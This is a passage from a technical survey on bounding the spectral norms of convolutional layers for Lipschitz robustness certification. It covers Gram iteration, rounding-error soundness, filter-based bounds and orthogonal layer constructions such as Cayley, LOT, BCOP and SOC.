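None of the m terms is larger than the first, so the estimate is at most m^(1/2ᵗ) times the true norm. For a matrix with 64 singular values, the estimate is at most 6.7% too high after five products and 0.2% after ten. This bound holds for every matrix and doesn't depend on a random start.

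If σ₁ is strictly larger than σ₂, the excess is eventually about σ₁ · (σ₂/σ₁)^(2ᵗ)/2ᵗ, multiplied by the number of singular values equal to σ₂. The number of correct digits then roughly doubles at each step. If σ₁ and σ₂ are equal, the excess only halves at each step. For example, the 64-by-64 identity matrix has norm 1, and its estimates are 8, 2.83, 1.68 and 1.30. Layers trained to be nearly orthogonal are close to this case, so they need more steps.

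Delattre and colleagues extend the method to other matrix norms, but their claim that it converges quadratically for all of them is false in general. Quadratic convergence means that each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one. If the largest absolute row sum replaces the Frobenius norm, the estimates for the example block are 4, 3.464, 3.330 and 3.255, and the error soon only halves at each step. Their proof compares the error with a sequence that also only halves at each step. The estimates are still upper bounds but need more steps to become tight.

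### Keeping the numbers in range

Repeated squaring soon exceeds the range of ordinary floating-point numbers. If a layer's norm is 17.6, five products raise it to the 32nd power, about 7 × 10³⁹, while the largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the norm is very small, the iterates round to zero, and so does the estimate, which would certify every radius.

To prevent this, the program divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each product. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the Frobenius norms before the first three divisions, the bound is

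σ₁ ≤ s₁ · √(s₂ · √s₃).

In the example, the factors are 3.317, 0.923 and 0.992, which again give 3.180. In practice, the program adds up the logarithms of the factors and restores the scale at the end. If a factor is left out, the guarantee no longer holds.

### From matrices to layers

Gram iteration needs the matrix entries, so it can't just apply the layer to vectors as power iteration does. For circular padding, *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* applies it to each frequency block and takes the largest result, which bounds the norm of the circular layer and converges to it. The blocks are small, and a graphics processor can multiply many of them at once. For a zero-padded layer, the blocks can come from a circular convolution on a slightly larger input, or a correction factor can account for the frequencies that the original blocks miss.

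Delattre and colleagues propose another version for zero padding, which convolves the filter with itself. For the filter (−1, 1, −1), the result is (1, −2, 3, −2, 1), which is the filter of the Gram matrix away from the borders. Each further step convolves the latest filter with itself. With several channels, the method also sums over output channels, as in a matrix product. Finally, it adds the absolute values of the weights for each input channel, takes the largest sum and applies the appropriate root.

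This value is a sound upper bound for every image size. The frequency response multiplies each weight by a wave of magnitude 1, so the sum of the new filter's absolute weights is at least as large as its frequency response at any frequency. Taking the root then gives a value of at least M, the peak norm of the original frequency response over all frequencies, and no zero-padded convolution has a norm above M.

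The paper's theorem describes convergence to the zero-padded norm, but the program's value converges to M. For the filter (−1, 1, −1), the program's value is 3 at every step, even on three points, where the zero-padded norm is 2.414. Convergence can also be slow. For the filter (1, 3, −2), M is 4.37, and three steps give 4.90, 4.71 and 4.55. Frequency blocks on a larger circle are usually better for a certificate, because their limit never exceeds M and they use the faster Frobenius norm.

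The same theorem's Frobenius version is unsound as printed. It multiplies a sum of squares by k², where k is the filter width, but the proof requires n², where n is the image width. For a 3-by-3 filter of ones, the printed formula gives 7.55 after one step, which is below the true norm of 8.95 on a zero-padded 32-by-32 image. The error does not affect the published algorithm, which uses absolute sums instead.

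### Accuracy, time and memory

In the test on 100 random matrices, Gram iteration exceeded the true norm by 0.0007% after 10 steps and by 0.000005% after 11. Ten steps took 1.8 milliseconds. Power iteration took 10 milliseconds for 100 steps and was still 0.14% too low. A full decomposition took 1.5 seconds. Gram iteration does far more arithmetic per step than power iteration, but graphics processors compute matrix products efficiently.

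The paper also reports times for square matrices with up to 50,000 rows, but the times for the largest are not credible. Ten products of 10,000-by-10,000 matrices require about 2 × 10¹³ operations. Finishing them in the reported 1.9 milliseconds would take about 10¹⁶ operations per second, far more than a single graphics card can perform. The timer may have stopped before the card finished.

Seven steps of Gram iteration on the frequency blocks took 0.039 seconds for all the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18. The full decomposition took 185 seconds and gave the same network bound to the precision reported. Power iteration with 100 rounds took 0.71 seconds.

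The paper compares training times for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on layers whose norm exceeds 1. An epoch, one pass through the training images, took 11.4 seconds without the penalty, 31.9 seconds with Gram iteration, 95 seconds with power iteration and about 6,750 seconds with the full decomposition. Over ten runs, accuracy was 93.48% with Gram iteration and 93.32% without the penalty.

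*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* reports that both versions of Gram iteration use a lot of memory. In its experiments, the frequency-block version ran out of memory when used to train ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Much of this memory stores intermediate matrices for computing gradients. In the 2023 experiments, an explicit gradient formula reduced memory use for ResNet18 on 224-by-224 images from 9.8 to 4.3 GB. Computing a certificate doesn't require gradients, and a program can further limit memory use by processing the frequencies in batches.

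Memory is a more basic problem for the self-convolution version, because the filter's width almost doubles at each step. A 3-by-3 filter becomes 129 by 129 after six steps. In single precision, the final filter takes about 270 MB with 64 input channels and about 17 GB with 512.

Delattre and colleagues tested this version on random 3-by-3 filters and 32-by-32 images. They compared the estimate after six Gram steps with the exact norm of the full zero-padded matrix. Memory limited the test to 32 channels, because larger matrices did not fit. The self-convolution version was the most accurate of the methods tested, and 100 rounds of power iteration gave an estimate below the true norm.

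### Rounding errors in the norm

The proof of the Gram bound assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding can put a single-precision operation off by about 6 parts in 100 million. When Gram iteration has nearly converged, its bound can exceed the true norm by less than that, so rounding may push the computed bound below the norm. Rounding may also have affected the 2023 measurements, in which power iteration overestimated the norm of 10-by-10 matrices by 0.0006 on average. In exact arithmetic, power iteration cannot overestimate the norm.

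Such errors can be exploited. Tobler and colleagues found that rounding in the earlier certifier by Leino and co-authors could turn the Lipschitz constants of a model with tiny weights into zero. With a zero constant, the certifier will certify any radius whenever the margin is positive.

Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code, and used exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Exact fractions bring their own difficulty, since repeated products make them longer and longer. After each product, the program divides by an upper bound r on the Frobenius norm and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. If M is the matrix before the step, M′ the shortened result and e a bound on the norm of what was cut off, then

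‖M‖ ≤ √(r · (‖M′‖ + e)).

The program applies this inequality from the last step back to the first. It must also never underestimate a square root, so it replaces a guess g for √x with (g + x/g)/2, which is never below √x for positive g.

Dafny verified that the returned number is at least the spectral norm for every matrix and every number of steps. The proof takes some standard facts as axioms, including that the spectral norm of a Gram matrix is the square of the original matrix's spectral norm, and that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm. The verified certifier covers dense ReLU networks without biases. It took 20 minutes to compute the bounds for the Fashion-MNIST network, which has 12 hidden layers and 1,664 hidden neurons.

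Ordinary floating point can also be sound if the program tracks rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, runs Gram iteration in double precision and adds up bounds on its errors. He proves that the result never falls below the true norm and reports that the method is orders of magnitude faster than using exact fractions. It works well because the errors are small. For a matrix with p rows and Frobenius norm 1, the standard error model bounds the error in a computed Gram matrix by about p × 10⁻¹⁶, apart from underflow.

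### Rounding errors in the network

Even with a sound norm, rounding in the network itself can make a certificate false. Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes that the network computes exactly, but real networks use floating-point numbers. Murray searched for images that their verified certifier approved even though the single-precision network's answer changed within the certified radius. He found 30 for each of three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, his search found no false certificate for an ordinary test image.

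Murray then altered the digit network to make rounding errors larger. He added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this barely changes the outputs, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the cancellation leaves large errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

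Increasing the Lipschitz constant can't solve this problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no finite constant derived from the weights covers it. Murray instead requires a larger margin. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between two class scores and ε is the radius, the computed score difference must exceed

L · ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the score difference at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it for every input within the radius. The method obtains these bounds by tracking the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by slightly more than its spectral norm and adds new rounding error. The method also checks that no number can overflow.

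This check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network with a double-precision run recovered most of the loss. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it is unverified. Both the theory and the program are for dense networks.

Convolutional layers would need further work. Treating the unrolled matrix as a dense layer would be sound, but for most real layers it is too large to store. Frequency blocks are much smaller, but they contain sines and cosines, which a program can only approximate, so it would also have to bound the approximation errors. The self-convolution version uses only additions and multiplications until the final root, so it would be easier to run with exact fractions, but its filters grow rapidly.

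## Bounds computed from the filter alone

The exact method and power iteration both take longer on larger images, although the filter has the same weights at every image size. The extra time matters most during training, when a program may have to compute every layer's norm after every step. A bound that depends only on the filter takes the same time to compute at any image size, and the same value is valid for all sizes.

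A bound computed from the filter alone must hold for every image size, so it cannot be smaller than M, the peak norm of the frequency response, which the layer's norm approaches as the image grows. The methods below replace M with quantities that are quicker to compute. Using one in a certificate requires knowing how far it can exceed M and whether its computed value can fall below M.

### The reshaping shortcut

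Yoshida and Miyato's shortcut, which Miyato and co-authors (2018) also used, is to rearrange the filter weights into a matrix and take its norm. For filters of height h and width w, the matrix has c_out rows and c_in · h · w columns. Singla and Feizi (2021) note in *Fantastic Four* that this adds almost nothing to training time, because the weights change slowly enough that one round of power iteration per step keeps the estimate current.

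In the running example, the shortcut gave √3, but the true norm is 3. The shortcut never gives more than the true norm as long as the filter fits inside the image. Its matrix contains all the weights applied to the patch beneath the filter at one output position, so it is a submatrix of the unrolled matrix, and a submatrix never has a larger norm than the full matrix.

In Singla and Feizi's measurements on a pretrained ResNet18, the shortcut gives between 37% and 61% of the norm for circular padding and stride 1 in the 16 layers with 3-by-3 filters. If it gave half the norm for each of ten layers, the certified radius would be about 1,000 times too large.

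### The Fantastic Four bound

Multiplying the norm of the reshaped matrix by √(hw) gives an upper bound on the layer's norm. If the input is a single wave whose amplitudes in the different channels form a vector a, then the input at each of the hw filter positions is a times a complex number of magnitude 1. Stacking these hw copies gives a vector of length √(hw) · ‖a‖, which the reshaped matrix maps to the output amplitudes. The norm of each frequency block is therefore at most √(hw) times the norm of the reshaped matrix.

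Singla and Feizi apply the same argument to four arrangements of the weights:

| Arrangement | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | c_out | c_in · h · w |
| Tall | c_out · h · w | c_in |
| Mixed | c_out · h | c_in · w |
| Mixed, with height and width exchanged | c_out · w | c_in · h |

The tall matrix produces hw separate results from one copy of a. Their sum, weighted by the wave's factors, has norm at most √(hw) times the norm of the stack. A mixed matrix takes several copies of a and also has several results to add. For example, w copies and h results give a factor of √w · √h. All four arrangements have the same factor, so the bound is √(hw) times the smallest of the four norms.

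For the running example, this bound is √3 · √3 = 3, which equals M. For the 3-by-3 filter with weights 1 to 9, one mixed matrix is the filter itself, which has norm 16.85. The bound is 50.5, which is larger than M = 45.

All four matrices are parts of the unrolled matrix. For a mixed matrix, taking outputs from a single column of the image and inputs from a single row makes every displacement in the filter occur exactly once. At stride 1, the layer's norm is therefore at least the largest of the four norms, and the bound is at most √(hw) times too high. A 3-by-3 filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere reaches this limit. The layer copies its input, so its norm is 1, and all four matrices also have norm 1, but the bound is 3.

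Singla and Feizi's proof covers circular padding. They justify this choice with results on how close circulant and Toeplitz matrices become as they grow, but those results do not give a sound bound for any particular image. Yi bounded the frequency response at all frequencies, so his result bounds M and also covers zero padding. His theorem lists only the two mixed matrices, but the argument above does not depend on which frequencies fit the image, so the bounds from all four matrices hold for zero padding too.

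Yi also gives a simpler bound, the sum of the spectral norms of the hw channel matrices, one for each filter position. It is exact for the identity layer, and for the running example it gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. On five ResNet18 filter sizes with 3-by-3 filters, it was 1.26 to 2.20 times the circular norm, compared with 1.10 to 1.63 for the mixed matrices. It took less than a tenth of the time. Since both are upper bounds, a program can compute both and keep the smaller.

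### One output channel at a time

Araujo and colleagues bound each output channel separately. If a layer had only output channel i, each of its frequency blocks would be a single row, and the norm of a row is its length. Let Mᵢ be the greatest length this row reaches at any frequency. The ceiling for zero-padded layers then applies to this one-channel layer, so its norm is at most Mᵢ. Different channels fill different places in the output vector, so their squared lengths add, and

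‖W‖ ≤ √(M₁² + M₂² + … ),

with one term for each output channel. Araujo and colleagues reach the one-channel step by extending an identity of Widom's, which compares the product of two Toeplitz matrices with the Toeplitz matrix of the product of their frequency responses.

The bound equals M when there is one output channel. If there are more, it combines the channels' worst cases, which may not all occur for the same input. For example, an identity layer with 64 channels has M₁ = M₂ = … = 1, so the bound is 8 although the norm is 1. No Mᵢ exceeds M, so the bound is at most √c_out times M.

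Araujo and colleagues estimate each Mᵢ with the grid search described earlier, but their measurements suggest that they omitted the correction factor it needs. On 20 filters taken from a trained network, the computed value averaged 0.992 of the true norm for filters of shape 1 × 3 × 3 and 0.984 for 32 × 3 × 3. In the same comparison, the exact circular method averaged only 0.431 for the smaller filters. Riesz's lemma rules out a ratio that low for a 3-by-3 filter on any image wider than three pixels, so the figure probably comes from a programming error.

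A slight underestimate does little harm when the value is only a training penalty. Araujo and colleagues added such a penalty to adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured rather than certified, rose from 42.6% to 45.7% under one strong attack and fell from 86.4% to 80.8% on unaltered images.

### The filter as a four-way array

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* improves on the Fantastic Four by keeping the filter's four indices separate. Let K[c, d, p, q] be the weight that connects input channel d to output channel c at filter position (p, q). The tensor norm ‖K‖σ is the largest value of

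|Σ K[c, d, p, q] · a_c · b_d · s_p · t_q|

over all complex vectors a, b, s and t of length 1. For an array with only two indices, the same definition gives the spectral norm. The paper proves that at stride 1

‖K‖σ ≤ ‖W‖ ≤ √(hw) · ‖K‖σ.

For the upper bound, fix a frequency (θ, φ) and let s and t be the waves s_p = e^{iθp} and t_q = e^{iφq}. The largest value of the sum over a and b is then the norm of the frequency block. These waves have lengths √h and √w, so dividing by the lengths makes them unit vectors. The tensor norm is a maximum over all unit vectors, so it is at least the norm of the block divided by √(hw).

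The lower bound follows from the reshaped matrices. The norm of the wide matrix is also a maximum of this kind, but with a single vector of c_in · h · w free entries in place of the product of b, s and t. This extra freedom cannot lower the maximum, so the tensor norm is at most the norm of the wide matrix, which is at most the norm of the layer. The tensor norm is likewise at most the norm of each of the other three arrangements, so the tensor-norm bound is never above the Fantastic Four bound.

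The bound equals M when waves are among the best choices for s and t, as they always are for 1-by-1 filters, where s and t are single numbers. For the identity layer with a 3-by-3 filter, the best s and t put all their length on the central position, which a wave cannot do, and the bound is again 3. For filters with more dimensions, the factor is the square root of the number of filter positions, such as √27 for a 3-by-3-by-3 filter.

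The vectors must be complex even though the weights are real. Take a one-dimensional layer with two channels and a filter of width 2, which applies the left matrix to the point itself and the right one to its right-hand neighbour:

```
1   0        0  1
0  -1        1  0
```

On four points with circular padding, the block at frequency π/2 has rows (1, i) and (i, −1), and its norm is 2. If s is a real unit vector, it has the form (cos β, sin β), and the weighted sum of the two matrices is a reflection, which has norm 1. The tensor norm over real vectors is therefore 1, and the resulting bound is √2, which is less than the block's norm. With s = (1, i)/√2, the tensor norm becomes √2 and the bound is 2, which equals the block's norm. The paper gives a two-dimensional example in which using real vectors gives a bound of 4 for a layer with norm 8.

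### When the computed number is not a bound

The theorem uses the true maximum, the tensor norm, which the program has to search for. The program holds three of the four vectors fixed, chooses the best possible fourth, and repeats this for each vector in turn. The value never falls from one step to the next, but the search can stop at a local maximum. Every value it returns comes from unit vectors, so it is at most the tensor norm. If it is smaller, multiplying it by √(hw) may not give an upper bound.

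A small layer shows the danger. Let a layer double its first channel and move its second channel one place to the left. Its norm is 2. As a filter of width 2, it has these matrices for the point itself and its right-hand neighbour:

```
2  0        0  0
0  0        0  1
```

The tensor norm is 2, which gives a valid bound of 2.83. But if the starting vectors point mostly towards the second channel and the second filter position, the search converges to 1. The computed bound is then 1.41, and a certificate based on it would overstate the radius by 41%. This happens for about 14% of random complex starting vectors.

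*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* recommends several restarts when no good starting point is available. In this example, ten restarts would almost certainly find the true maximum. When a filter's norm is unknown, agreement between restarts suggests that they have found the maximum but doesn't prove it.

Computing the norm of a general four-way array is NP-hard, because one can encode a graph in such an array so that its norm gives the size of the graph's largest clique, which is itself NP-hard to find. This result does not apply to small convolution filters, because only their two channel dimensions grow large. Fixing s and t leaves an ordinary matrix norm, so a program could search a fine grid of choices for s and t.

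For 3-by-3 filters, that grid would need eight dimensions. Restricting s and t to waves leaves only the two frequencies θ and φ, and the maximum over them is M, the quantity the tensor norm is used to bound. A grid with ten samples per dimension requires 100 frequency blocks. Gram iteration can bound the norm of each block from above. Multiplying the largest of these bounds by the Riesz factor, 1.106 for this grid, gives a bound that holds at every image size and is at most about 11% above M. This method seems better than the tensor norm for certifying a finished network with 3-by-3 filters.

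The Fantastic Four bound is also easy to compute soundly, since its four matrices are small enough for Gram iteration. Power iteration can again underestimate the bound. In one test with 512 channels, 3-by-3 filters and a stride of 4, it gave 89.98 after 150 rounds, below the layer's norm of 90.12. This layer can be rearranged into one with 1-by-1 filters, for which the formula is exact, so the shortfall must come from the computation.

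### How tight the bounds are

*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* compares both bounds with the layer's norm, for filters with random Gaussian weights and for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. The random layers had 64 to 512 channels, zero padding and 32-by-32 images. The ratios of bound to norm were:

| Layers | Fantastic Four | Tensor norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 1.65–1.73 | 1.01–1.04 |
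| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 2.16–2.21 | 1.01–1.08 |
| Gaussian, 7 by 7 | 2.60–2.65 | 1.03–1.13 |
| ResNet18, 3 by 3, stride 1 | 1.12–1.56 | 1.01–1.43 |
| ResNet18, 3 by 3, stride 2 | 1.99–2.15 | 1.08–1.13 |
| ResNet18, 7 by 7, stride 2 | 3.53 | 1.82 |
| ResNet18, 1 by 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Random matrix theory explains the Gaussian results. A large matrix with p rows, q columns and independent standard normal entries has a spectral norm of about √p + √q. With c input and c output channels and k-by-k filters, the entries of a frequency block have standard deviation k, so its norm is about 2k√c. A mixed matrix has kc rows and columns, so its norm is about 2√(kc), and the bound is k times that. The ratio of the bound to the block's norm is therefore about √k, or 1.73, 2.24 and 2.65 for filter widths of 3, 5 and 7, close to the measured values.

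For the tensor norm, any fixed choice of s and t leaves a c-by-c matrix with standard normal entries, whose norm is about 2√c. Choosing the best s and t adds little when there are many channels, so the bound is also about 2k√c. Gaussian filters are an especially favourable test because no filter position matters more than another. In trained filters, some positions matter more than others, and the tensor-norm bound is up to 43% too high for the 3-by-3 layers.

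These excesses multiply through a network. For the 13 layers with 3-by-3 filters and stride 1, the product of the ratios is about 6 for the tensor norm and 29 for the Fantastic Four. In a plain stack of these layers, using these bounds instead of exact norms would shrink the certified radius by the same factors.

The first layer of ResNet18 is the worst case for both bounds. Ignoring its stride of 2, as the Fantastic Four calculation does, nearly doubles the norm. The bound of 28.89 that Singla and Feizi report is 1.81 times this stride-1 norm, and therefore 3.5 times the norm at the layer's actual stride.

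The tensor-norm calculation uses the rearranged layer with 4-by-4 filters, so the factor √(hw) is 4 instead of 7 and the bound is 14.91. Part of the remaining excess comes from the row and column of zeros that the rearrangement adds, since the factor counts those positions too. But Gaussian 7-by-7 filters with stride 2 need the same zeros, and their ratio was only 1.14 to 1.16, so the trained weights probably account for most of the difference. The Fantastic Four bound could also use the rearrangement, which would improve its results for strided ResNet18 layers.

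### Use in training and certification

Both bounds are fast enough to compute at every training step. In the tensor-norm paper, one epoch of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took 141.0 seconds without a penalty, 143.6 with the tensor norm, 143.7 with the Fantastic Four and 242.5 with the bound of Araujo and colleagues. The best accuracy was 74.99% with the tensor norm, 74.91% with the Fantastic Four and 73.84% without a penalty.

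On 224-by-224 images, Singla and Feizi's penalty made an epoch 9.7% longer, while limiting the exact circular singular values made it 216% longer. The gap between their bound and the true norms shrank as they increased the penalty.

Singla and Feizi also used their bound in a certificate for networks with one convolutional hidden layer. The certificate uses a limit on how quickly the network's gradient can change, rather than the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This limit grows with the square of the layer's norm, so overestimating the norm by 50% multiplies the limit by 2.25. With adversarial training, they certified 91.25% of handwritten digits and 29.26% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. Accuracy on unaltered images was 97.08% for the digits and 46.56% for CIFAR-10.

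## Layers built to have a known spectral norm

Computing a layer's norm accurately is of little use for certification if the norm is large. In an ordinary network the product of the layer norms is huge, and a sharper estimate cannot bring it below the network's true Lipschitz constant. Ordinary training is not designed to keep that constant small or, as Brau and colleagues point out, to push the class boundaries away from the images. Most work on Lipschitz certificates therefore builds each layer so that its norm is at most 1 throughout training. The product is then at most 1 at any depth, and training only has to produce large margins.

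Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit. A penalty in the training loss pulls the norms towards 1 but doesn't guarantee that they meet the limit. A parameterization feeds freely trained numbers into a formula whose output always meets it. Manifold optimization starts from orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, and takes only training steps that keep them orthogonal. Most of the layers below are parameterizations.

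### Why dividing by the norm is not enough

The simplest parameterization divides the filter by its spectral norm. On four points with circular padding, the filter (−1, 1, −1) has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, so dividing by 3 gives 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Ten such layers preserve the wave (1, −1, 1, −1) but shrink all the other waves by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the classes differ mainly in those waves, the margins almost vanish, but the certificate must still use L = 1.

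Training also suffers, because backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transposed matrices. These have the same singular values, so the early layers learn almost nothing about the waves that the later layers shrink. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for keeping all singular values close to 1 and credit the observation to Anil and co-authors.

All singular values of an orthogonal layer equal 1. Each of its frequency blocks F is unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal, which means that F*F is the identity. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length, so the constructions make its rows perpendicular and of length 1, which still gives a norm of 1. These networks usually replace ReLU too, because it sets negative numbers to zero. A common substitute, MaxMin, sorts the numbers in pairs, which only changes their order.

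### Clipping the singular values

Sedghi and colleagues used frequency blocks to limit norms in 2018. To keep a layer's norm at or below c, their program decomposes each block, lowers every singular value above c to c, and transforms the blocks back into a filter. The result is the closest matrix to the original in Frobenius norm among all matrices with norm at most c.

Clipping at c = 1 changes the frequency responses in the running example from −1, 1, 3 and 1 to −1, 1, 1 and 1. The inverse transform gives a circulant matrix with first row (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This matrix has norm 1, but the filter now has four nonzero weights instead of three. On an image, a clipped 3-by-3 filter can become as large as the image. Cutting the example's filter back to three weights leaves (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is half the original filter and has norm 1.5.

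A second round of clipping and cutting lowers the norm to 1.125, and a third to 1.031. Each round reduces the excess over 1 to a quarter of its previous value. In general, alternating the two steps converges to a small filter that meets the limit, but the norm may still be slightly too high after any finite number of rounds. A certificate would therefore require a final step that divides the filter by a sound bound on its norm. Sedghi and colleagues found a single round good enough for training and repeated it every 100 steps.

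"The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers" capped the singular values of each convolution at a constant c to improve ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error of a 32-layer residual network fell from 6.2% to 5.3% with c = 0.5 and to 5.5% with c = 1, but rose to 6.7% with c = 0.1. Clipping the singular values of the rearranged filter matrix instead also reached 5.3% at best. The network also contained batch normalization, which rescales each channel by trained factors, so the caps on the convolutions did not bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

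### Orthogonal blocks from the Fourier transform

Instead of clipping the singular values, a layer can set them all to 1. Trockman and Kolter (2021) do this with the Cayley transform. Their layer computes the frequency blocks of a freely trained filter, forms A = B − B* from each block B, and uses

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

in place of B. Since A* = −A, the eigenvalues of A are imaginary numbers ia. Those of Q are (1 − ia)/(1 + ia), which have magnitude 1, and Q is unitary. The earlier two-channel block with singular values 3.180 and 0.944 changes as follows:

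```
    B            A = B - B*          Q

 3  -1            0  -1            0   1
 0   1            1   0           -1   0
```

Both singular values of Q are 1. The diagonal of B has no effect here, because B − B* cancels it.

LOT, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, uses Q = B(B*B)^(−1/2), which replaces every singular value by 1 and keeps the singular vectors. For the same block it gives

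```
0.970  -0.243
0.243   0.970
```

LOT approximates the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method. Each step replaces a singular value σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from 0.5, the first four steps give 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. For σ between 0 and 2, the formula never gives more than 1, so stopping early leaves singular values too small, which keeps a certificate valid. However, a value that starts at 0.01 reaches only 0.53 after ten steps.

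The iteration produces two matrices, one converging to the square root of B*B and the other to the inverse of that square root. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) swaps the two in its description, so a program that followed it would turn each singular value σ into σ² instead of 1.

Block reflectors (BRO), which Lai and co-authors introduced in 2025, need no iteration. The block is

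Q = I − 2V(V*V)⁻¹V*,

where V is a trained matrix with fewer columns than rows. Q reverses every vector that is a combination of V's columns and leaves every vector perpendicular to them unchanged, so it preserves length. If V is the single column (1, 1), Q has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). A square, invertible V would be useless, because the formula then gives −I whatever the weights are.

### The price of working with frequencies

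Transforming such blocks back generally gives a filter as large as the image, so these layers transform the image, multiply at each frequency, and transform the result back, even at inference. Prach and colleagues count n²c² operations for the multiplication with c channels, compared with 9n²c² for a 3-by-3 convolution. But the multiplication uses complex numbers, and Hu and colleagues report that current software does not support these at the low precision that BRONet, a network of BRO layers, would need to use faster hardware.

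Training takes more computation and memory because each step must orthogonalize n² blocks and store intermediate results for the gradients. For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image, Prach and colleagues' formulas give about 6 million stored numbers per layer for Cayley and 168 million for LOT. On a 224-by-224 image, LOT would need about 8 billion.

The guarantee also holds only for wrap-around images of the size used to compute the blocks. For example, the clipped filter (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) is orthogonal on four points because all four of its frequency responses have magnitude 1. On eight points, the same weights have norm 1.31, because the larger circle also samples the frequency π/4. A program must therefore recompute the blocks whenever the image size changes.

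Hu and colleagues note that LOT and BRO commonly use zero padding, which avoids mixing opposite edges of the image. If the program surrounds the image with zeros, applies the orthogonal layer to the larger image and crops the output to the original size, the norm stays at or below 1, but the layer may no longer be orthogonal. For example, shifting four numbers one place to the right and filling the gap with a zero loses the last number, so the shift has singular values 1, 1, 1 and 0.

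### Orthogonal layers with small filters

Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel layer with circular padding and a stride of 1 is orthogonal, meaning it preserves length, only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. Their theorem sets no limit on filter size, but it is false without one, since the clipped filter above has four nonzero weights and preserves length on four points. For 3-by-3 filters, the theorem holds on any image at least five pixels wide.

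Several channels allow more. BCOP, a construction by Li and co-authors (2019), starts from a projector P, a matrix that keeps one part of a vector and removes the part perpendicular to it. If x_r is the vector of channel values at position r, the layer

y_r = P x_r + (I − P) x_{r+1}

leaves one part in place and moves the other by one position. For two channels, one choice is

```
       0.5  0.5                0.5  -0.5
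P =                  I - P =
       0.5  0.5               -0.5   0.5
```

Every weight of this filter is nonzero. Its frequency block, P + (I − P)e^{iθ}, leaves one of two perpendicular components of its input unchanged and multiplies the other by a number of magnitude 1, so it is unitary at every frequency θ. The image size only determines which frequencies occur, so the layer is orthogonal with circular padding on images of any size. With zero padding, its spectral norm is at most 1.

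A k-by-k filter combines k − 1 horizontal steps of this kind, k − 1 vertical ones and an orthogonal 1-by-1 layer, which accounts for the 2k − 1 trained matrices that Prach and colleagues list. BCOP orthogonalizes these matrices with the Björck–Bowie iteration, which applies the same formula, σ(3 − σ²)/2, to each singular value σ. If the program computes P as UUᵀ from an imperfectly orthogonalized U, the eigenvalues p of P may lie between 0 and 1. The magnitude of p + (1 − p)e^{iθ} is still at most 1, so here too, stopping the iteration early doesn't raise the spectral norm above 1.

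BCOP works at a stride of 1, and adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) extends it to larger strides. AOC is the default in the software library that *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes. If a filter's width equals its stride s, the patches it covers do not overlap, and the layer is orthogonal whenever its rearranged filter matrix is. AOC places an s-by-s filter of this kind after a BCOP filter of width k + 1 − s and merges the two into one k-by-k filter. For k = 3 and s = 2, both parts are 2 by 2. The network can then run the layer as an ordinary convolution, and on ImageNet it takes at most 1.13 times as long as an unconstrained one.

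### Exponentials of filters

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), by Singla and Feizi (2021), takes the exponential of a filter L:

exp(L)x = x + Lx + L²x/2! + L³x/3! + …

Here L²x means applying the filter twice, and so on. To obtain L, the program flips a trained filter, exchanges its input and output channels, and subtracts the result from the original filter. This makes the matrix of L skew-symmetric, meaning its transpose is its negative. Its eigenvalues are therefore imaginary numbers iy, so the eigenvalues of the exponential are e^{iy}, which have magnitude 1.

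The program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. Prach and colleagues report 5 terms for training and 12 for inference, after scaling L so that its norm is at most 1. If the scaling bound is sound, the omitted terms can change a singular value by at most 1% with 5 terms and by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 12.

Singla and Feizi's proof assumes circular padding, but their code pads with zeros. Boissin and colleagues call the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine. If the code adds the same number of zeros on both sides each time it applies L, there is in fact no harm. On three points, for example, the filter (−a, 0, a) has the zero-padded matrix

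```
 0   a   0
-a   0   a
 0  -a   0
```

which is still skew-symmetric, so its exponential is still orthogonal. The same is true of images and any number of channels, because a zero-padded matrix comes from deleting matching rows and columns of a larger skew-symmetric one.

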